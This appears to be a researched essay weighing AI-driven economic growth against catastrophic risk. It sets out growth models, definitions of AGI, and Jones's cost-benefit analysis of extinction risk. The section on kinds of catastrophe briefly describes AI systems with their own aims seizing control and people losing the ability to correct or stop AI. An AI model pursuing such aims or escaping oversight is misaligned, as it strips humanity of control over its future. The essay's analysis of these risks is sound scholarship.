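# AI-Driven Economic Growth and Catastrophic Risk at Different Levels of AI Capability

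## Growth, capability levels and catastrophe: what the terms mean

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to make economies grow much faster than they do now. Many of them also think it could lead to human extinction or something nearly as bad. Could AI make the world very rich without endangering it? If so, would that still be true of later, more capable AI?

Some writers expect a long economic boom under human direction, with AI far beyond human ability arriving much later or not at all. Others think the boom would take power away from most people, or from everyone. A third group expects the most dangerous systems to arrive before measured growth rises. These writers disagree about how AI and economies work, but they also use "AGI", "transformative AI" and "catastrophe" to mean different things, and some of their definitions presuppose an answer to part of the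 dispute.

### Growth rates and levels

Growth compounds, so small differences in the annual rate become large differences in the size of the economy. An economy that grows at a rate *g* for *t* years ends up (1 + *g*)^*t* times its original size. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) therefore recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working back to the annual rate. If incomes double in that time, they grow by 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. For comparison, output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year over the past 150 years.

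| Annual growth | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |

A growth boom means sustained growth of total output at about 10 percent a year or more. Total output grows with population as well as with output per person, but the difference between the two growth rates is small compared with a jump from 2 to 10 percent. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, estimates that output in the advanced countries has grown about twentyfold since the industrial revolution. A twentyfold rise takes about 150 years at 2 percent annual growth, 31 years at 10 percent, and less than 12 years at 30 percent.

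The later growth accelerates, the faster the economy must then grow to reach a given size by a given date. Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit rates will come soon, make this point too. For example, if growth stays at 2 percent for five years, the economy must then grow by about 25 percent a year for the next ten years to reach ten times its present size.

### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" is usually used to link AI to growth. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A longer version of the definition gives three ways AI could qualify. It could do, without human help, all the work of the scientists who develop some epoch-making technology. It could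 do the jobs that earned more than half the world's wages in 2016, or that made up most full-time employment, at about the cost of hiring people. Or the epoch-making technology could itself be an application of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons. By this third route, AI could transform the world without making it any richer, for example through a leap in surveillance.

Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, quantified the comparison. World growth rose from roughly 0.1 percent a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1 percent after it, a tenfold acceleration. Growth now runs at 2 to 3 percent, so Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that could raise it to 20 or 30 percent, enough to double the world economy in under four years. As Cotra explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the test is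 what would happen if the developers sold the systems freely and people used them wherever it was profitable. If the developers instead kept them for military advantage, transformative AI would exist but have little effect on the growth statistics.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses "transformative AI" in a much stronger sense than Karnofsky does. It defines the term as a suite of programs that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than people, and treats it as interchangeable with AGI. Growiec and Prettner also expect such AI to improve itself until it is decidedly superhuman, and to take over important decisions. Their usage makes it hard to describe an AI-driven boom in which people stay in charge. Karnofsky's allows for one, because AI could transform the economy through a few domains, especially science, while lacking many human abilities.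 Two authors who disagree about whether "transformative AI" is survivable may therefore have quite different machines in mind.

### Levels of capability

Unlike "transformative AI", which refers to AI's effects, the other common terms describe its abilities. Three levels of ability matter for the debate. Today's AI agents carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with limited supervision. They surpass experts at some kinds of work and fall short at others. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is far better at nearly all cognitive work than human organisations or the best individual humans.

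*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives the most concrete account of the distance between the upper two levels. It defines AGI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is a rather low bar. The much higher bar for superintelligence is to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that only matched human experts at everything would fall somewhere between the two. It could do a large part of the world's paid work, which is why so much of the argument about growth concerns systems in this range.

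The upper border, between human-level AI and superintelligence, is not firm, however. Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and they count large collectives of AI agents among the possible routes to it. A boom run by human-level AI would involve enormous numbers of copies. If they cooperated well enough, they might already amount to a superintelligence, with no further invention needed. Anyone who wants the boom without superintelligence has to explain what would prevent the copies from collectively becoming one.

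The lower border is disputed. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI had been reached, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that the player must work out without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software around it and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The organisation behind the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

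More test results will probably not settle whether AGI has arrived, because people use different criteria for it. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, by Musser, distinguishes generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, judges by generality and concludes that AGI arrived with the language models of several years ago. Joscha Bach, an early researcher in the field, judges by how efficiently a system learns and thinks AGI has not arrived yet. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, complain that recent writers have replaced the old cognitive meaning (flexible competence in new situations) with an economic one (the ability to do a large share of useful human work).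 The economic meaning is more useful for questions about growth, but the cognitive one may matter more for questions about control, since a system that copes well with situations nobody planned for is also harder to contain.

Commercial interest also influences how terms are defined. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a definition that suits their own plans and account of the risks. Genewein and colleagues decline to draw exact lines because they start from a theory in which intelligence varies continuously, so any threshold is a convention. The theory defines intelligence as an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily.

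As of December 2026, AI meets some definitions of AGI but remains short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues describe it. Their list of recent AI achievements includes a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. It also includes translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. AI's abilities are uneven. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on a test of ordinary computer use. Economic growth is still near its old rate of about 2 percent.

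### Kinds of catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all real influence over the future and any realistic way of getting it back. They insist that evidence for one is not evidence for another. People live all over the world and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so to cause extinction, an AI that wrecked every major institution would still need another way to kill the survivors. Disempowerment could happen without any disaster, while the population remained large, healthy and prosperous.

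Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that run important parts of the world. It is the most direct route to disempowerment. AI systems with aims of their own might seize control, or people might hand it over through a series of individually reasonable decisions until nobody could take it back. If people later recover control, the episode may have been terrible but not existential.

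People can also lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI well before any harm is visible. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo calls the day this happens the point of no return. It might be the day a system finishes training. Kokotajlo argues that economic growth is therefore a poor measure of danger, because growth could accelerate years before or after the point of no return.

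Power concentration is the danger that a small group of people will use AI to gain lasting control of a state or the world economy. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves the term for cases where a few actors severely disempower the majority and the resulting order "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Solving the technical problem of controlling AI would not remove this danger and could increase it. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes for the sake of argument that AI reliably does what its operators want. In that case, the operators would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who have always been able to withhold it.

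It is unclear whether lasting rule by a few people counts as existential. Sienicki and Sienicki define disempowerment as something that happens to humanity, but they don't say how influence must be spread among people for humanity to have it. If ten people ruled through obedient machines, some humans would still have influence. Under this definition, one reader could see a permanent dictatorship as the loss of humanity's future, while another could see it as a very bad government.

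Mass harm through misuse is defined by its cause, and its results could range from a local disaster to extinction. A group might use AI to make a pathogen or to attack the systems that supply food and power, and the AI might work as its makers intended. Even billions of deaths would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors kept the means to rebuild.

A boom is survivable, in the plain sense, if people stay alive and civilisation can carry on. This definition doesn't cover who governs, whether anyone can remove them, or how much of the new wealth reaches people whose work no longer earns much. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described one such future in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. In it, elections continue, and the candidate who offers the best material gifts wins. Voters accept this because they are getting rich,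 while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears. Nobody has died in this scenario and incomes have soared, but democracy has ended in all but name.

### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Writers use it to add up risk over time, so that they can compare a fast boom with a slow one, or an early superintelligence with a late one. At a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving twenty years is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, so the chance of catastrophe in that period is about 18 percent. The total is below 20 percent because each year's 1 percent applies only if the world has survived until then. Over a century, the same rate gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.

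Cumulative risk, *H*, is the hazard rate added up over time, here 20 times 0.01, or 0.2. The chance of survival is approximately *e*^(−*H*), which again gives 0.82. If the hazard rate stays at any fixed level above zero, the sum grows without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If the rate falls fast enough, the sum stays below a finite limit. For example, a hazard of 1 percent a year that halves every ten years adds up to only about 0.14 over all future time, which leaves an 87 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Passing quickly through a dangerous period can therefore be worthwhile if a safer one follows, and some economists have built formal models of this idea. The reasoning applies less well to a single dangerous step, such as switching on a system that nobody could later switch off, because that step may carry the same probability of catastrophe however slowly people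 approach it.

An estimate of catastrophic risk is hard to interpret unless its author says which catastrophes it counts and over what period. Growiec and Prettner, for example, model only AI takeover. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and accept that the total risk is therefore higher than their estimate. Someone who counted those risks and permanent dictatorship as well could reach a much higher hazard rate without disagreeing with them about any facts.

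## The view that growth will be gradual and ordinary institutions can govern it

Many economists accept that AI's abilities are rising fast but still expect growth to pick up slowly. If they are right, workers will have decades to change jobs, and governments will face AI's effects at about the pace they faced electricity's. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ more because of beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than because of beliefs about the pace of AI progress. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to "weak links", hard-to-automate tasks on which output depends.

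The history of earlier technologies supports the economists' view. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electrification took about fifty years to transform American factories and cities, partly because firms first had to redesign their factories and reorganise their work. Engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet followed, while American income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. In a talk for the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones suggested that good ideas become harder to find within any one technology, so each new technology may only have kept growth from slowing down. AI could do the same. Jones regards this as the pessimistic extreme and expects AI to change the economy profoundly, but over roughly twenty-five years.

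### Why output depends on the least automated tasks

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks most production is limited by its weakest step. To sell a phone, a company has to design it, obtain the chips, assemble it, ship it and repair it when it breaks. Doing four of these steps brilliantly is worth little if the fifth fails. Computers show the same effect across a whole economy. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near that much more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

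Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model. In a simplified version, output *Y* comes from many tasks, done in amounts *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on, which combine as follows:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ, called the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Any value below 1 makes every task essential, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The arithmetic is easier at 0.5, where the formula becomes 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + … . Suppose there are two tasks and the economy does 10 units of each, so output is 5. If machines raise the first task to 100 units, output rises to 9.1. As the first task grows without limit, output approaches 10 but cannot exceed it, because the economy still does only 10 units of the second task.

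Either people or machines can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

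These estimates rest on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. They had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each period. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The logic of weak links would still hold, but the historical evidence would no longer give it much support.

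The model also shows how much unlimited free software would raise output. Suppose machines could do everything that software now does, in infinite quantity, and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so output rises by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. The share of GDP matters because it reflects how much a shortage of software is holding back the rest of the economy. If software were very scarce, people would spend more than 2 percent of their income on it.

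The result is less secure for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti count as a third of GDP. Unlimited automation of this work would raise output by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by 50 percent if σ is 0.5. Output would more than triple if σ is 0.75 and become infinite if σ is 1.

Some evidence supports a low value. If computing could easily make up for a shortage of other things, people would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. Instead, as Jones pointed out in the San Francisco Fed talk, the share of American GDP paid to computers fell from about 3 percent to about 2 percent over twenty-five years, even as computers spread everywhere. But those computers did a limited range of work. AI that keeps taking over new tasks would remove one weak link after another, and a calculation for a fixed set of tasks can't show how fast that would happen.

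### When growth would accelerate

Jones and Tonetti therefore add research to the model. New ideas let machines do more tasks, and the machines then help find more ideas, so growth leads to more growth. The tasks that still need people limit this growth, even as their number shrinks. Jones and Tonetti run two main simulations, which they regard as extremes.

In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. Growth rises slowly from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are only 13 percent richer than they would have been without any acceleration. For about seventy-five years, growth looks the same whether or not machines will eventually be able to do everything. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task. If a few percent of tasks always need people, growth falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which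 Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work.

In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe a possible economy. The numbers are preliminary, and Jones's slides for a May 2026 lecture show growth of 13 percent at the point where the March draft had 9.6 percent.

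American growth is still well below the 4.2 percent at which the faster simulation begins, so the economy is not yet on that path. But the difference between the two simulations matters a great deal to anyone who relies on slow growth, because a boom around 2040 would leave governments fourteen years to prepare, while they would have most of a century in the slower simulation. Jones expects something in between, and writes in the journal version of the essay that growth could pass 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links.

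### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas think growth of 4 or 5 percent a year is a more reasonable expectation for the next ten to fifteen years, but they don't deny that a boom is possible in theory, since an ordinary textbook model can produce one. When people work with machines, each extra machine normally adds less than the one before, because there are only so many people to use it. If machines can also do the people's work, this limit disappears. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output, including the output of new machines, so growth need not slow down. Moll and Imas argue that anyone who expects this soon is making five assumptions about the real world, usually without stating them, and that all five must hold.

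One assumption is that automation is fast and reaches the whole economy. Moll and Imas instead expect "long and variable lags" between what AI can do and what the economy produces, a phrase they borrow from Milton Friedman's account of monetary policy. For example, driverless cars completed the American defence department's desert race in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving.

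People must also keep spending heavily on what machines make. The alternatives Moll and Imas have in mind are messy jobs, goods that people value because another person provides them, and physical inputs that stay scarce. An economy's growth rate is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by what people spend on each. If the automated part grows by 30 percent a year but takes only a tenth of spending, it adds 3 percentage points to total growth. As its products become cheaper, people may well spend more of their income on nursing, land and live music, which would further reduce the automated part's weight in total growth.

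Growth requires people to buy the output and firms to invest in producing it. Demand could fall short if automation takes wages away from the people who would have been customers. Even if AI can run a new factory at almost no cost, nobody will build it without expecting to sell what it makes. Unlike new workers, who would spend their wages, AI agents have no wants of their own and create demand only through their owners and the people they serve.

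The fourth assumption is that no AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value. Its importance is probably the easiest to exaggerate, because an attack that destroyed 1 percent of output in one year would hardly end a boom with 15 percent annual growth. To keep growth in single digits, attacks would have to be frequent or very destructive, or deter firms from using AI at all.

Finally, AI has to automate research so thoroughly that technology advances explosively. But research has weak links too. A program can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but doctors still need years to find out which are safe.

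Together, these doubts make a strong case against a boom in the next few years but a weaker one against a boom in the 2040s, and Moll and Imas say they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100. The assumptions also partly depend on one another. If AI automated research, it would probably produce better robots, which would make fast automation of the whole economy more likely. Someone who gave each of the five assumptions a one-half chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of all five at about 3 percent, which would understate the probability of a boom.

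### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow change, but they reason from the way people take up new technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption by people and firms. Each has its own speed limits. New methods can arrive quickly while a hospital is still deciding whether to buy an existing product, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects on the economy and society to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to earlier transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet.

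They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and object to treating AI as a separate species with a will of its own. In the future they describe, AI is far more advanced than in 2025, people and organisations keep control of it, and controlling it makes up a growing part of human work. They don't claim that progress will stop there. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have planned for an industrial society but could not have foreseen computers. That limit is reasonable for a forecast, but it means their case for human control covers only AI up to a certain level.

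By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine the pace of transformation. They reject what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which they attribute both to the heads of AI companies and to some of the industry's fiercest critics. They are equally critical of people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to adapt to them.

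Kapoor and colleagues support their doubts about automated research with an experiment in which AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. This gap helps explain why AI can prove difficult theorems but still fail to write an acceptable paper. But much of AI research has a measurable goal, such as training an equally good model at lower cost, so AI might speed up a good deal of it before any agent can write a paper that reviewers accept.

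Narayanan and Kapoor examine accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend), but they think that if AI is a normal technology, its drawbacks will probably resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. They favour addressing catastrophic risks through resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

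Kapoor and colleagues now call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central, with alignment as only one part of a larger set of defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case a safeguard in one company's model does little against an attacker who can use another model without it. A hospital with good backups is safer whichever model the attacker uses. This argument is strong where people misuse AI but much weaker where AI systems are out of control, because people can recover from an attack only if they still run the institutions that would organise the recovery.

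### What the gradual view expects of government

Slow change makes a government's task easier. Over two centuries, the share of American workers in agriculture fell from more than 80 percent to 2 or 3 percent, with no lasting rise in unemployment. Jones makes the same point about radiologists in an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and AI's help with it has made them more productive at the rest.

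The economic models leave out government almost completely. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms hire workers and machines at market prices, and nobody has to enforce contracts or protect property. Jones leaves the sharing of the gains to politics, because large enough gains should allow a deal that makes everyone better off. For that to happen, voters must still be able to make a government agree to the deal, even if many of them have lost the earnings that gave them bargaining power. Jones has also proposed a tax on AI chips, perhaps ten times their price. The revenue would fund safety research, and outside inspectors would verify that China imposes such a tax too. Only a very capable state could collect that tax from some of the richest companies in the world.

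Kapoor and colleagues say more about institutions, which they regard as an important source of stability but in need of serious reform. Their example is medicine, where some people predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. Kapoor and colleagues accept the objection that clinical trials will still take years, and ask how to make the trials faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. For this to work, regulators have to be able to tell a good simulation from a bad one, companies have to obey the regulators, courts have to enforce the rules, and voters have to remove a government that lets the regulators fail. The 2025 and 2026 essays both start from a society in which these conditions more or less hold, and neither is mainly a defence of them.

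The argument also depends on such institutions because regulation, professional norms and political resistance are among the things that slow AI's effects. A government that suspended them to win a race with a rival would speed up change and be less able to manage it. Even the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues want would remove some of the delay, since faster drug trials would bring AI's discoveries to patients sooner.

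### Late benefits and early harms

Jones raises the hardest objection to the gradual view. Weak links delay the benefits of AI because output can't soar until machines have taken over nearly all the essential tasks, but damaging just one of those tasks is enough to do great harm. In the economy with two tasks and an output of 5, the same formula gives an output of 9.9 if the first task improves a hundredfold and 0.1 if it becomes a hundred times worse.

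An attacker therefore doesn't need AI that can run an economy. Jones warns that AI that is superhuman only at software engineering would be enough to hack the financial system or a virology lab. In the interview with Stanford's business school, Jones imagines someone shutting down the electricity grid or setting the balances at a large bank to zero, and says Anthropic's model Mythos may already hack as well as the best people. Jones also imagines a terrorist using AI to design a contagious virus that is deadlier than Ebola and causes no symptoms for a month. The world has so far avoided nuclear war partly because very few people could start one, and Jones doubts it would be as lucky if all eight billion people could cause a catastrophe on that scale.

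The objection makes the simulations much less reassuring. After Jones and Tonetti presented them at a seminar in February 2026, Balsinde's summary in *Past Automation and Future* concluded that a seventy-five-year delay might give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and AI's existential risks. Jones's slides from that month end with advice to use the intervening years to prepare. The May slides add that the "downside risks could come sooner". In the June interview, Jones says the slow simulations were once reassuring for the same reason, but is more worried now than a year earlier. Jones, who has also modelled how much extinction risk faster growth could justify, became a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, after making these remarks.

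Moll and Imas acknowledge the possibility of such attacks, since their fourth assumption is that none will do serious economic damage. But they count an attack as a reason to expect less growth. A collapse of the banking system would therefore confirm their forecast of slow growth, even though it is the kind of harm that slow growth was supposed to leave time to prevent.

Resilience is a better reply. A link in Jones and Tonetti's model is a kind of task across the whole economy, such as banking. If hackers wipe out the accounts at one bank, its competitors can keep working, and good backups might let it reopen within days. Attackers also have weak links. Someone with the design for a virus still has to make it, probably in a laboratory, and Jones grants that most such designs might fail, although an attacker could try a hundred of them. Hacking is the more immediate danger because it needs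 fewer physical steps, but a virus is harder to recover from. A vaccine would have to go through clinical trials, the same bottleneck that makes Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI will rapidly cure most diseases.

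## The view that growth must be weighed against the chance of extinction

If AI could cause a catastrophe long before it makes people rich, slow growth does not guarantee safety, and someone has to decide how much danger the eventual wealth would justify. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) treats this as a cost-benefit problem. An imagined social planner, who chooses what is best for society and can enforce the choice, decides how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. The answer depends heavily on how much people still want more consumption once they are rich.

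### When to switch the AI off

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and each year carries a probability δ of human extinction. After *T* years, consumption per person has risen from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is *e*^(−δ*T*). Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and risk occur at once. If humanity survives, consumption per person then stays at *c* forever.

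Let *u*(*c*) be the benefit, or utility, that a person gets from a year of life at consumption *c*, with death counted as zero. If there are *N* people and the planner discounts the future at a rate ρ, expected welfare is:

*W* = *e*^(−δ*T*) × (*N*/ρ) × *u*(*c*₀*e*^(*gT*))

Running the AI for another year brings a probability δ of losing *u*(*c*) for every person in every future year. It also raises consumption by a fraction *g* in all those years, which is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption. The loss and the gain fall on the same people over the same years, so *N* and ρ cancel. The planner should continue as long as the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal, which happens when:

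*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from the usual American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That makes a year worth $250,000, about six times average annual consumption of $40,000, so *v* is about 6 today. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises until it reaches *g*/δ.

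How fast *v* rises depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If today's consumption counts as 1, then *v* = 6 + ln *c*. Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, so that *g*/δ is 10. For *v* to rise from 6 to 10, ln *c* must reach 4, so consumption must grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about one in three.

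The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. It is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, the utility function becomes *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, and *v* = 7*c* − 1. The planner then stops after consumption has risen by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent risk of extinction.

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on. At 1.5 percent, the ratio is 6.67. With logarithmic utility, the planner then runs the AI for about 6.7 years, consumption nearly doubles, and the total risk is about 9.5 percent. The table shows Jones's results for yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent, and others that follow from the same formulas.

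| Yearly risk | Risk aversion | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 (logarithmic) | 140 | 1.2 million times | 50% |
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.5% | 1 | 6.7 | 1.9 times | 9.5% |
| 2% | 1 | 0 | none | 0% |
| 0.5% | 2 | 11 | 3 times | 5% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 times | 1.4% |
| 2% | 2 | 0 | none | 0% |

Under logarithmic utility, halving the yearly danger from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would, oddly, raise the total chance of extinction from a third to a half, because the planner would use the AI for much longer. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk that the planner accepts approaches 63 percent. This seems a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility for decisions of this kind. Jones was also surprised by the one-in-three result, according to an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic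 Policy Research, *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024).

The average also obscures a conflict of interest between rich and poor, because poorer people have more to gain from growth. With logarithmic utility, someone who consumes a tenth of the American average has a *v* of about 3.7. At a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, the average American would never want the AI switched on. If everyone's consumption grew at the same rate, the poorer person would want it to run for 13 years, at a total extinction risk of 23 percent.

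### Infinite riches and longer lives

Some people expect AI to lead to a "singularity", in which growth accelerates without limit. If risk aversion is above 1, even infinite consumption would add surprisingly little to utility. When risk aversion is 2, for example, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite consumption would make each year of life only one-sixth better.

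Jones uses a second model to calculate what one-time risk of extinction, taken when people adopt the AI, would be worth accepting for infinite consumption. If the alternative were no growth at all, the planner would accept a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually make people very rich too. At Jones's 2 percent discount rate, it provides half of the possible gain, so the acceptable risk falls to 7.1 percent. For 10 percent growth without a singularity, the acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. If risk aversion is 3, these limits are 2.6 percent and 1.9 percent, respectively. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing.

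Longer lives justify a larger risk because their value has no such ceiling. However rich people are, another year of life brings them another year's utility. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With risk aversion of 2 and 10 percent growth, the acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent. Faster growth contributes little to this, since by the same formulas halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if growth stayed at 2 percent.

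The planner adds up everyone's welfare, including that of people not yet born, and longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time. When Jones gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate about one and a half percentage points, the acceptable risk for a singularity without longer lives falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. With longer lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because the larger future population also counts for more.

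The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* questions the assumption that such a powerful AI would change death rates but not birth rates. If AI doubled population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the planner would accept a 52 percent risk of extinction. If the planner is also reluctant to gamble with the size of the population, that figure falls to 36 percent, or to 8 percent with a stronger reluctance. People who agree about what AI will do could therefore disagree about whether to build it because they value additional people differently.

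It is also doubtful whether longer lives can make up for a risk of extinction at all. Jones's planner is indifferent between the certain death of 10 percent of the population and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, though Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the second much worse. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that the two differ because having children can partly or fully make up for the risk of one's own death, but not for the risk of human extinction. If they are right, Jones's limits of 25 to 30 percent are too high.

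### When a planner would refuse

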